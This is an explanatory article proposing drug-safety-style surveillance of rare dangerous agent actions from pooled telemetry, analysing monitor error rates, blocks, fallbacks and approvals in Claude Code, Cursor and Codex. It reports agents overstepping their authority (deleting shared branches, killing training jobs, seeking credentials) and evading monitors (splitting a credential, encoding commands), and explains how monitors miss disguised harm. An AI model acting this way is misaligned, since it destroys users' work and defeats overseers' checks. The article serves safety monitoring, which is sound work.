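# Detecting rare dangerous agent behaviors from aggregated deployment telemetry

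## Why rare agent behaviors have to be looked for after release

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each action it requests is a tool call, and a session is one continuous piece of work for a user, often with many tool calls. Products that run agents keep records of their use, called telemetry. A developer with many users could pool those records and search them for dangerous behavior too rare to show up in testing. Drug regulators have long searched reports of side effects in much the same way. Using their methods on agent telemetry is a proposal, and most of the numbers that illustrate it below are invented and labelled as such.

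*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a real example of what such a search would look for. Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, which keeps an internal log of the agent's misbehavior. In the example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it was trying to do the job, but it took a vague request further than the user had authorized, with a command that permanently destroys work.

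Claude Code can now run with a monitor, here a second AI model that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. The monitor blocks any call it classifies as dangerous, and the agent may then look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user. The damage at stake can be much larger than a few lost branches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the monitor stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units, some of them in the middle of training jobs.

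Dangerous actions are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the interface other companies use to build Claude into their software. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, and most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are what the user wanted. When Anthropic evaluated its monitor, it used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff but had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping.

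### What a clean test leaves open

Developers' tests before release work for common failures but can miss rare ones, mostly because the test sets are much smaller than the volume of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of requests, and use after release at billions of requests a day.

Suppose a developer runs an agent through n independent test sessions and sees no dangerous deletion. If the true chance of one is p per session, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

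(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If no events occur in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and presented it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations. None of the published series that Eypasch checked contained a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. By the rule, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

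In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 10,000 test sessions of an agent and sees no dangerous events. That result is compatible with a rate as high as 3 events per 10,000 sessions, or 3,000 a day if users run 10 million sessions daily. The true rate may be far lower. But even if it were 1 in 100,000, the 10,000 tests would come out clean about 90% of the time, and users would still encounter 100 events a day. To lower the upper limit to one event a day, the developer would need 30 million clean test sessions.

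A small test can help forecast a rare behavior even if the behavior never appears in it. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test request, the probability p that a model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This could be done by repeating each request many times, but in most of their experiments they computed p with less compute from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A request that doesn't produce the behavior on one try may still have a small, nonzero p. They convert the ten highest values of p to a score, −log(−log p), which in the extreme tail rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extend this line to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. From 900 requests, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse cases. But someone has to name the behavior in advance, and the forecast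 assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution.

The rule of three also assumes that sessions after release resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for agents, so its ceiling of 3/n may not hold in real use. Running 100 tasks 100 times each yields 10,000 sessions but only 100 kinds of request. Real use also drifts away from what the testers had in mind. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. People also supervise the agent differently as they get used to it. Newcomers let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. A test that fixes the length of the task and the habits of the user will miss behaviors that depend on either. OpenAI's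 *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose internal use the company paused after seeing failures that its evaluations had not captured.

### Why one user's view is too small

Rare behaviors are also hard for users to notice. At the invented rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions, a programmer who runs 1,000 sessions a year would see the behavior about once a century. A company with 200 such programmers would see it twice a year, probably in different teams, and each team could reasonably blame a badly worded request. The agent's developer, with 10 million sessions a day, would have 100 cases in a day, enough to check whether they share a model version, a tool or a way of phrasing the request.

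Pooling also supplies a denominator for calculating rates. Fifty complaints about deleted branches in a million sessions is a rate a thousand times higher than fifty in a billion. Epidemiologists use the term "exposure" for the amount of use in which the event could have occurred. Jiang and Colditz (2026) point out in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that AI incident reports yield neither rates nor valid comparisons without a defined population at risk.

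When enough runs are monitored, even finding no events of a given kind helps limit how common they could be. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. If "tens of millions" is read cautiously as 20 million and the runs are treated as independent, the rule of three puts the rate of such events below about 1.5 in 10 million. No test suite of the usual size could establish a limit nearly that low, but this limit covers only OpenAI staff's use of the agents and only events that the monitor can recognize.

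A developer's pooled data also has gaps. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of harm are scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and other firms, so no single actor sees them all. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from other companies' software into sessions. To protect privacy, its analysis also leaves out any group of actions that comes from too few customers, and a new, rare behavior would start out in such a group.

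### The precedent in drug safety

Medicine faced this problem earlier. Studies before a drug's approval generally enroll no more than 3,000 people, according to Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them has could still affect as many as 1 patient in 1,000. The participants also differ from later patients, who may be older or younger, have other illnesses and take other medicines. So after approval, regulators keep collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and search them for drugs and events that are reported together more often than expected. This field is called pharmacovigilance.

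Modern pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after release, grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In 1961 the Australian doctor McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide for morning sickness. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, 20% of these babies had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of births normally. One attentive doctor can notice an increase that large, but to detect smaller effects, countries needed to combine their doctors' observations. The World Health Organization began a programme to do this in 1968 with 10 member countries. By 2019, according to *WHODrug*, it had 165.

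A vaccine case from the 1990s shows how the system works for a much rarer effect. RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. In trials before its approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The US public health agency CDC noted that this was not significantly more than among infants given a placebo. The vaccine was licensed in the US on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, which CDC made public in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

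Fifteen reports of intussusception proved very little. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with 1.5 million doses and a normal frequency of about 15 cases per 100,000 children, and said the number might be no higher than expected. The comparison is rough because one figure counts doses and the other counts children, and because doctors do not report every case. But the reports gave investigators a reason to look. CDC and its partners ran two large investigations, and CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer took the vaccine off the market in 1999.

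*Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in trials of more than 60,000 infants and found no link to intussusception. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports that surveillance after release then found an added risk of 1 to 2 cases per 100,000. An event that never occurred among 60,000 participants could still have a rate of 5 per 100,000.

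The 15 reports were what drug-safety specialists call a signal, a pattern in the records that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. A signal can also come from chance, from publicity that prompts more doctors to report, or from differences between the people who take a drug and those who do not. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, hold that such reports can reveal associations between drugs and events but cannot support conclusions about cause. The same caution applies to an agent. If blocked deletions double in the week after a new model's release, the model may be attempting more reckless deletions, the monitor may be stricter, or the first people to switch may have the most branches to clean up.

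### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Several authors have already proposed applying parts of this system to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting, a term it takes from medicine, and Balendran and colleagues develop a version for AI used in healthcare. The closest work on agents is by Jiang and Colditz, who followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each in a test environment and found that agents explored outside their assigned folder in 18% of tasks. A few thousand tasks are enough to study a behavior that common.

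The likenesses are mostly statistical. Many people use the same product under conditions that nobody tested, and the serious events are few and fall on people who have never heard of one another. The observers are imperfect, whether doctors or monitors, so some events go missing and some false alarms get in. In both fields a suspicious count needs a separate inquiry before anyone can blame the product. The differences are these:

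- A developer knows how much use there was. Databases of drug reports hold little information on how many people took the drug, as Tan and colleagues note, whereas a developer can count the sessions and tool calls in its own product.
- Many of the records concern near misses. A side-effect report usually starts with a patient who is already ill, while a block marks a deletion that never ran. Other high-risk industries collect near misses as routine, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI.
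- A developer can replay the event. Doctors sometimes give a patient the suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, and the patient bears the risk. An engineer can rerun a session in a copy of its environment as often as necessary, though OpenAI warns that a replay does not always repeat the original action.
- A developer can act within hours, by tightening a monitor's rules or withdrawing a model. RotaShield had been in use for most of a year before the first 15 reports had accumulated.
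- The product keeps changing. A drug's molecule is the same in March and in October. Anthropic made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026, a change that would raise the number of blocks even if the agent behaved exactly as before. Counts from before and after such a date are not directly comparable.
- An agent may react to being watched, which no molecule does. OpenAI describes a model that split a login credential into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognize it. If blocks become rarer, the agent may have become safer, or it may have found a route that the monitor does not cover.

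## What blocks, fallbacks and approvals record

Most of the records a developer could pool come from moments when a rule, a monitor or a person decides whether an agent's action may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a monitor replaces most approval prompts, a single command can pass through several such decisions, and only some leave a record that a developer could count as a block. We can trace these decisions in the earlier example, where an agent set out to delete branches on a shared server.

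### One command through auto mode

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code checks each command in a fixed order, starting with any rules that the user or the user's company has written. A deny rule stops the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with "python", but keeps narrower ones. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that its author did not anticipate. For example, "git push" can delete a branch on a server, so a user who has allowed every command beginning with those words has also allowed the deletion, and the monitor never receives the command.

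Anthropic documents the event records that Claude Code can export to a customer's own systems, which are separate from Anthropic's operational telemetry. Each permission decision produces an event with the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and its source. If an allow rule let a deletion through, the source would be "config". The source is also "config" when the permission mode determines the decision or the tool counts as inherently safe, and the event does not show which of the three applied. Another event follows once the tool has run. By default, neither event includes the text of the command, so the log would show that the agent ran a shell command but not that it deleted branches.

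If an action matches no rule and only reads data or edits a file inside the project, Claude Code lets it run without the monitor, with a few exceptions. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can review them in version control, which stores earlier states of the code. If an exempt edit does harm, it won't appear in the count of blocks.

The branch deletion is neither a read nor an edit, so it goes to the monitor, which works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err toward blocking. The command runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor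 to approve something, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. In this case, the monitor's input includes the agent's request for a list of branches, but not the list itself.

If the second stage blocks the deletion, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is the name of the rule the monitor applied, such as "Data Exfiltration". That name is probably the most useful thing recorded for counting blocks, because it sorts them into categories from the start. The block also appears in the user's list of recent denials, and a company can attach a small program to capture the exact command.

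Claude Code also refuses a command when the monitor's answer never arrives or makes no sense. Those refusals are technical failures, and a developer should count them separately from the monitor's blocks. A count of the monitor's blocks would leave out some of the worst deletions an agent could attempt, because commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting the whole file system or the user's home directory don't go to the monitor by default. In a terminal, the user instead gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers.

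After a block, the agent has instructions to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary. If the monitor blocks a branch deletion, for example, the agent might list the local branches and ask which ones to remove, or it might retry the deletion with a differently worded command. This next step can be better evidence of the agent's behavior than the block, because the monitor may have blocked the action by mistake, while a retry is the agent's own choice. The user can also allow the action from the list of denials. An override suggests a false alarm, though people can override correct blocks too.

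The fallback to manual approval, which follows three blocks in a row or twenty in total, lasts only until the user approves the action. It is rarer than a block and more informative to a developer. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reports, the chance of false alarms on any three given checks would be 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the usual cause is that the monitor lacks information about the company's systems and keeps blocking a legitimate server. The cause can also be an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, which the limit is meant to stop. Unrelated false alarms are more likely to reach the limit of twenty, since a session with 5,000 checked actions would produce about twenty of them at the 0.4% rate.

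Unattended runs cannot fall back to manual approval because no user is present. In March 2026, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. A developer who counts only fallbacks to manual approval will therefore miss repeated blocks in unattended runs.

### How often the monitor is wrong

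Anthropic published error rates for the monitor in March 2026, both for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
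| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter would flag about 850, and the second stage would clear all but 40 or so. It also clears some dangerous calls, which raises the false negative rate on real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

That 17% comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. A standard way to put a range around so small a sample is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

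(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 out of 52, this formula gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. It gives 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate and 4% to 7% for the miss rate on synthetic attempts.

The formula accounts only for sampling error, and the 52 cases have other limitations. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, and the monitor may be worse at catching those. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter, which would tend to inflate the filter's result.

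In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

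Later figures look better, but they come from different tests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in a study of human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. The 17% figure remains more relevant for an overeager agent, though it describes a version of the monitor from early 2026.

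An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a weakness that matters a good deal for telemetry. The same command can do different things in different places. "make clean" normally deletes leftovers from building a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project, and that file could list the source code. The test used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command hides a destructive step, with other companies' models as the agent and the monitor. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. The researchers then replaced the monitor's usual check with one that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and reports the effects to the approving model, and harm fell to 6.9%.

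The exact percentages may not carry over to Anthropic's models. Still, a monitor that judges the text of a command will let through some harm that the text does not reveal. The log would record those harmful commands as ordinary accepted ones.

### Why nearly all blocks are false alarms

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds low, but dangerous actions are so rare that false alarms swamp the real catches. Suppose, with invented volumes, that the monitor checks 10 million tool calls in a day and that 100 of them are truly dangerous. At the March error rates:

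- The monitor blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous calls.
- It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 40,000.
- Real catches are therefore 83 of roughly 40,083 blocks, or about 0.2%.

Someone who read blocks at random would read about 480 for each one that caught a dangerous call. The false negative rate is very uncertain, but it hardly affects this ratio. The monitor would catch 91 dangerous calls if the rate were 9% and 70 if it were 30%, so the share of blocks that caught a dangerous call would be close to 0.2% either way. The false positive rate matters far more. If it were ten times lower, there would be 4,000 false alarms, and about 2% of blocks would have caught a dangerous call.

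This is tolerable for users, because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm, but it is a serious problem for someone looking for a rare behavior. If the number of dangerous attempts doubled, the daily total of 40,000 blocks would rise by only 83. Random variation alone would move that total by about 200 in either direction (the square root of 40,000), even if blocks were independent. The total number of blocks is therefore close to useless as a measure of danger. A narrower count could work much better. If all 83 extra blocks came under one rule that normally produces 100 a day, the increase would be easy to see.

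A developer would gain little from keeping and reading the calls that the fast filter flagged and the second stage then cleared, even though some of the monitor's misses must be among them. In the same example, the filter flags about 93 of the 100 dangerous calls and the second stage blocks 83, so this group contains about 10 dangerous calls. It also contains about 810,000 harmless ones, so about one call in 80,000 is dangerous, hardly better than the one in 100,000 among all calls. The number of calls in the group might still be worth tracking.

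### Blocks in other products

Other coding agents have similar monitors, but their published figures use different denominators. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Auto-review, the monitor in the code editor Cursor, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. It reviews only a small share of all actions because allowlists and a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can touch) handle many of the others. Blocks go first to the agent, with an explanation, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

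Cursor's monitor can open files in the project before it decides, so it might find a destructive step inside a script. Gomes and McPeak also tested whether the monitor's decision stays the same when a case is repeated. They write that if it allows a case six times and blocks it four times, the policy is usually unclear, and they used such cases to tighten it. This inconsistency adds noise to block counts, because whether a borderline case produces a record depends partly on chance.

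OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has a mode called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, using an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and got no review. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of 3.

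The Codex monitor denies about 1% of what it reviews, compared with 4% at Cursor. This difference doesn't show that Codex is the safer agent, because the two monitors review different parts of the agents' work under different policies, and a stricter sandbox sends more harmless requests to review. The closest public figure for Claude Code is per session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, contained at least one block.

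The Codex monitor also misses some bad behavior. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, and Trębacz and colleagues note that a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where the monitor would never receive the action. OpenAI (2026) describes other records that help fill the gap, including the user's prompts, tool results and every network connection the sandbox allowed or refused. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI system uses these logs to work out what the user asked for and what the agent was doing.

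According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews within one turn. Because the second limit counts only recent reviews, occasional false alarms do not add up to an interruption over a long stretch of work, but they can under Claude Code's limit of twenty in total.

### Requests that move to another model

Claude products have a second kind of fallback, largely unrelated to the first. Anthropic's more capable models run automated safety checks on every request, and if a request looks like offensive hacking or risky biology, a less capable model may answer it instead. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) report in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the substitute for Claude Fable 5 is Claude Opus 4.8. They describe the checks as deliberately conservative, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers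 them.

This record mostly reflects what the user asked for. When someone requests a working exploit and is switched to another model, the switch doesn't show whether the agent deletes things it shouldn't. However, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent could trigger a fallback by opening a file of exploit code that the user never mentioned. To learn anything about the agent from such a case, a developer would have to know whether the user or the agent brought the material in.

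The checks also differ between models. Opus 5 falls back for hacking requests but not for biology, while Opus 5.5 falls back for some biology requests and some work related to building advanced language models. A higher fallback rate for Opus 5.5 might therefore reflect only its longer list of restricted subjects.

These records are easy to misread. When the switch happens on Anthropic's servers, the reply normally contains a marker at the point where one model took over from the other. Later turns go straight to the substitute and carry no marker. Counting markers therefore underestimates how much of the work the substitute did, and sorting sessions by the model the user selected attributes Opus 4.8's actions to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues recommend using the detailed usage record, which shows the model behind each attempt. The model can also vary within a session, because if a helper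 agent runs into a refusal, only that helper moves to the other model.

In the logs that Claude Code exports, a refusal event can include a category such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic's documentation, the category is missing when the server has already retried the request on another model. A company could therefore count its successful fallbacks from these events, but could not tell which involved hacking and which involved biology.

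### What an approval is worth

Where no monitor decides whether to allow an action, the user does, and users nearly always approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The agent may have been proposing better actions, or people may have been reading the prompts less carefully, and the percentages alone don't show which.

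But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This figure doesn't measure danger either, because the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", and many who choose it presumably just want changes. It does show that people read plans and have opinions about them, whereas they seem to give much less thought to single commands.

An approval is therefore weak evidence that a command was safe, while a rejection is moderately good evidence that something was wrong. In Anthropic's study of human reviewers, paid testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, and nearly all prompts are presumably harmless. As a rough estimate, if both rates applied to the same people, a rejection would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by 13.6/3, or about 4.5, and an approval would multiply them by 86.4/97, or about 0.9.

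Surveys and incident reports suggest why approvals carry so little information. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers of systems that could cause physical or medical harm reported doing this more often than other developers for six of seven types of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, which would be a problem for any product that learns what to allow from past approvals.

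Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an approval prompt. In 31 of the 290 reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Many decisions are never logged as approvals. When a user chooses "don't ask again", that creates a rule, and later commands that match it in an interactive session are logged as "config", like any other automatic decision. One click can therefore authorize thousands of commands. Anthropic found in 2026 that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, which normally produces neither user approvals nor monitor blocks.

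The exported log shows whether the user chose "No" or closed the prompt without answering, but both count as "reject", and neither event includes a reason. The user may have spotted a dangerous deletion, noticed a typing mistake or changed their mind about the task. Users reject only 3% of prompts, so there are few enough rejections to follow up, at least by sampling. Anthropic found some of its 52 real cases this way.

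## Turning raw logs into events that can be counted

A block or a rejection records one decision, and a single incident can produce many such records. To get a usable count, a developer has to decide what makes up one event, which records describe the same event, what kind of event it was, and how much usage to compare the count with. Developers have published little about how they do this, so several of the rules here are proposals adapted from drug safety.

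### One agent, fifteen blocks

Suppose an agent tries to delete branches on a shared server during an unattended run, where repeated blocks do not hand control back to a user. The monitor blocks the command, and the agent keeps rewording and retrying it until it has been blocked 15 times. Those 15 blocks come from one session, one user and one organization. Now suppose that on the same day, 15 agents at 15 different companies each attempt such a deletion once and give up after being blocked. That also produces 15 blocks, but from 15 sessions, 15 users and 15 organizations.

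The 15 separate cases are much better evidence of a general tendency in the model than the single case, which could come from one strange instruction in one project. The single case's persistence is still worrying, though, and a plain count of sessions would not show it.

Repeats also make a count noisier. If 1,500 blocks in a day come from 1,500 independent sessions, chance alone moves the total by about 39 in either direction (the square root of 1,500). If they come from 100 sessions with 15 blocks each, the number of sessions varies by about 10, so the total varies by about 150. A developer who treats the blocks as independent will be alarmed by jumps that are due to chance.

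The right unit to count depends on the question. Counting tool calls suits questions about the monitor, such as how often it is wrong. Counting sessions shows how often a piece of work goes wrong, and counting users shows how many people it happens to. Counting organizations is useful because colleagues share settings, so one badly configured server can cause blocks for 200 people in the same week. A sensible default is to count sessions with at least one event and store the number of attempts, users and organizations alongside, since 40 sessions from 35 organizations deserve attention sooner than 40 from one.

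Sampling can make these differences harder to see. Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of 1.7 sessions each. The average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, so the sample probably contains only a small part of most people's work. A problem that recurs every day for the same person would usually look like an isolated case in this sample.

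### Removing duplicates

Drug regulators also have to identify duplicate reports. A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and a later update may be submitted as a new case. The reports often share no identifier, so regulators compare details such as the patient's age and sex, the drug, the reaction and the dates. When cases are few, missing duplicates or wrongly merging reports can change the count substantially. Two cases that are each reported twice could be counted as four, and two patients with similar details could be counted as one.

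A developer has an easier task within its own product, because it can give every session and tool call an identifier. Some reasonable rules would be:

- Merge all records of the same tool call. One blocked command may appear in the monitor's log, in the events exported to the customer and in a log that the customer's company keeps.
- Treat repeated attempts at the same goal within a session as one event, and keep the number of attempts. Matching the text of the commands is not enough. In its system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model encoding commands in an unreadable format to get around a monitor that was out of order. It is better to compare what the commands would have affected.
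- Start a new event when the agent changes its method. Mythos Preview sometimes searched for login credentials when it lacked access to a service. An agent that does this after a blocked deletion has done two different things.
- Assign helper agents to the session that started them. Otherwise a task split among ten helpers counts as ten sessions.
- Keep tests apart from real use. At OpenAI, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in roughly five months, and many of them were staff deliberately testing the system, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*.
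- Count a scheduled job once per organization in each period. A nightly job with a faulty instruction could otherwise add 30 sessions a month.

The developer should also keep the raw records, so that events can be recounted when some of the counting rules turn out to be wrong.

### Sorting free-form actions into categories

An agent can delete a branch with any of a dozen commands, or with a script it has just written. To count deletions, a developer has to classify all of these as the same type of event.

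Drug safety uses a fixed list of terms called MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has five levels, from 27 broad classes such as gastrointestinal disorders down to tens of thousands of specific terms. If a doctor writes that part of a baby's bowel has slid into the next part, a coder finds the matching term, intussusception, and the report then also counts at every level above it. A similar list for agents might run from "destroys data" through "deletes shared data" to "deletes branches on a shared server". Claude Code's rule names already provide part of such a list.

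The categories on a fixed list mean the same thing from month to month, so counts stay comparable, but the list leaves out any behavior that nobody foresaw. The alternative is to have a model describe each action in a few words and let software group similar descriptions into clusters. One cluster in Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls consisted of agents moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories, which a list written in advance would probably have left out.

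Cluster boundaries may change when the developer reruns the grouping, so an apparent rise in deletions may only mean that the software has moved some actions from one group to another. Clustering and the fixed list work best in sequence. The developer can use clusters to find a new behavior, then define it, add it to the fixed list and relabel any old logs that still exist.

A model usually assigns the labels, and its errors may all be in the same direction, in which case a larger sample would not remove them. Anthropic checked the labels in its study and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a tool call as having no human involved, but sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The published figure of 73% of tool calls with a human in the loop is therefore an upper limit.

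A change in a rare behavior is easier to see in a narrow category than in a broad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor blocks 10,000 destructive commands a day, 25 of which are deletions of shared branches. If a new model adds 40 more of these deletions a day, the count of all destructive commands rises by only 0.4%, while the count of shared-branch deletions rises from 25 to 65.

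- Under the broad heading "destructive commands", the total rises from 10,000 to 10,040. Random variation is about 100, so nobody would notice.
- Under "deletes branches on a shared server", it rises from 25 to 65. Random variation is about 5, and the increase is obvious.
- If the developer splits that category into 50 smaller ones, by command, operating system and so on, each rises from an average of 0.5 a day to 1.3. Even without the new model, four or five of the 50 would contain at least two events on a typical day, so no single one stands out.

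A hierarchical list of categories, like MedDRA, lets the developer count events at several levels of detail at once. Averaging dilutes rare events just as broad categories do. In the tool-call study, Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the average for each cluster. A cluster with 10,000 calls rated 2 and ten calls rated 9 would average about 2.01.

Categories also determine which events people read about. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but a later filtering stage did not pass them on to researchers, probably because it focused on a short list of more catastrophic risks. Pooled telemetry should catch mass deletions by an overeager agent.

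### Privacy rules that hide small groups

Logs of agents' work contain source code, customer records and private messages, so there are good reasons to restrict staff access to them. Anthropic's system Clio lets analysts study usage without unrestricted access to the logs. A model first writes a short description of each conversation. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A model then names each group, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users and gives analysts the names and statistics of the rest.

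The February 2026 study applied this general approach to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. It excluded clusters with too few distinct calls or too few customers, since a cluster from a single customer could reveal what that customer is building. But a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 tool calls would appear only about ten times in the sample. With a hypothetical minimum of 100 calls, the study would exclude a cluster of ten. The software might also group the ten calls into a large, harmless cluster, such as routine code maintenance, and lowering the minimum would not prevent that.

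Privacy limits also make results hard to check. Of the clusters Anthropic listed, the one with the highest average risk (6.0) involved agents building hidden ways to steal access keys and disguising them as ordinary features. Anthropic believes many such actions were security tests, but its staff could not inspect the underlying data to confirm this.

Because the study could not link calls into sessions, the agent with 15 blocked deletions would have left 15 apparently unrelated calls that no rule for duplicates could have merged. Unlinked calls also hide sequences. Searching for a password, reading a file and connecting to a server may each look harmless, and only their order shows that an agent used someone else's access without permission. Long tasks were also overrepresented because Anthropic sampled individual calls. An agent that edits 500 files for one job has 500 chances to enter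 the sample, compared with one chance for an agent that sends a single disastrous email.

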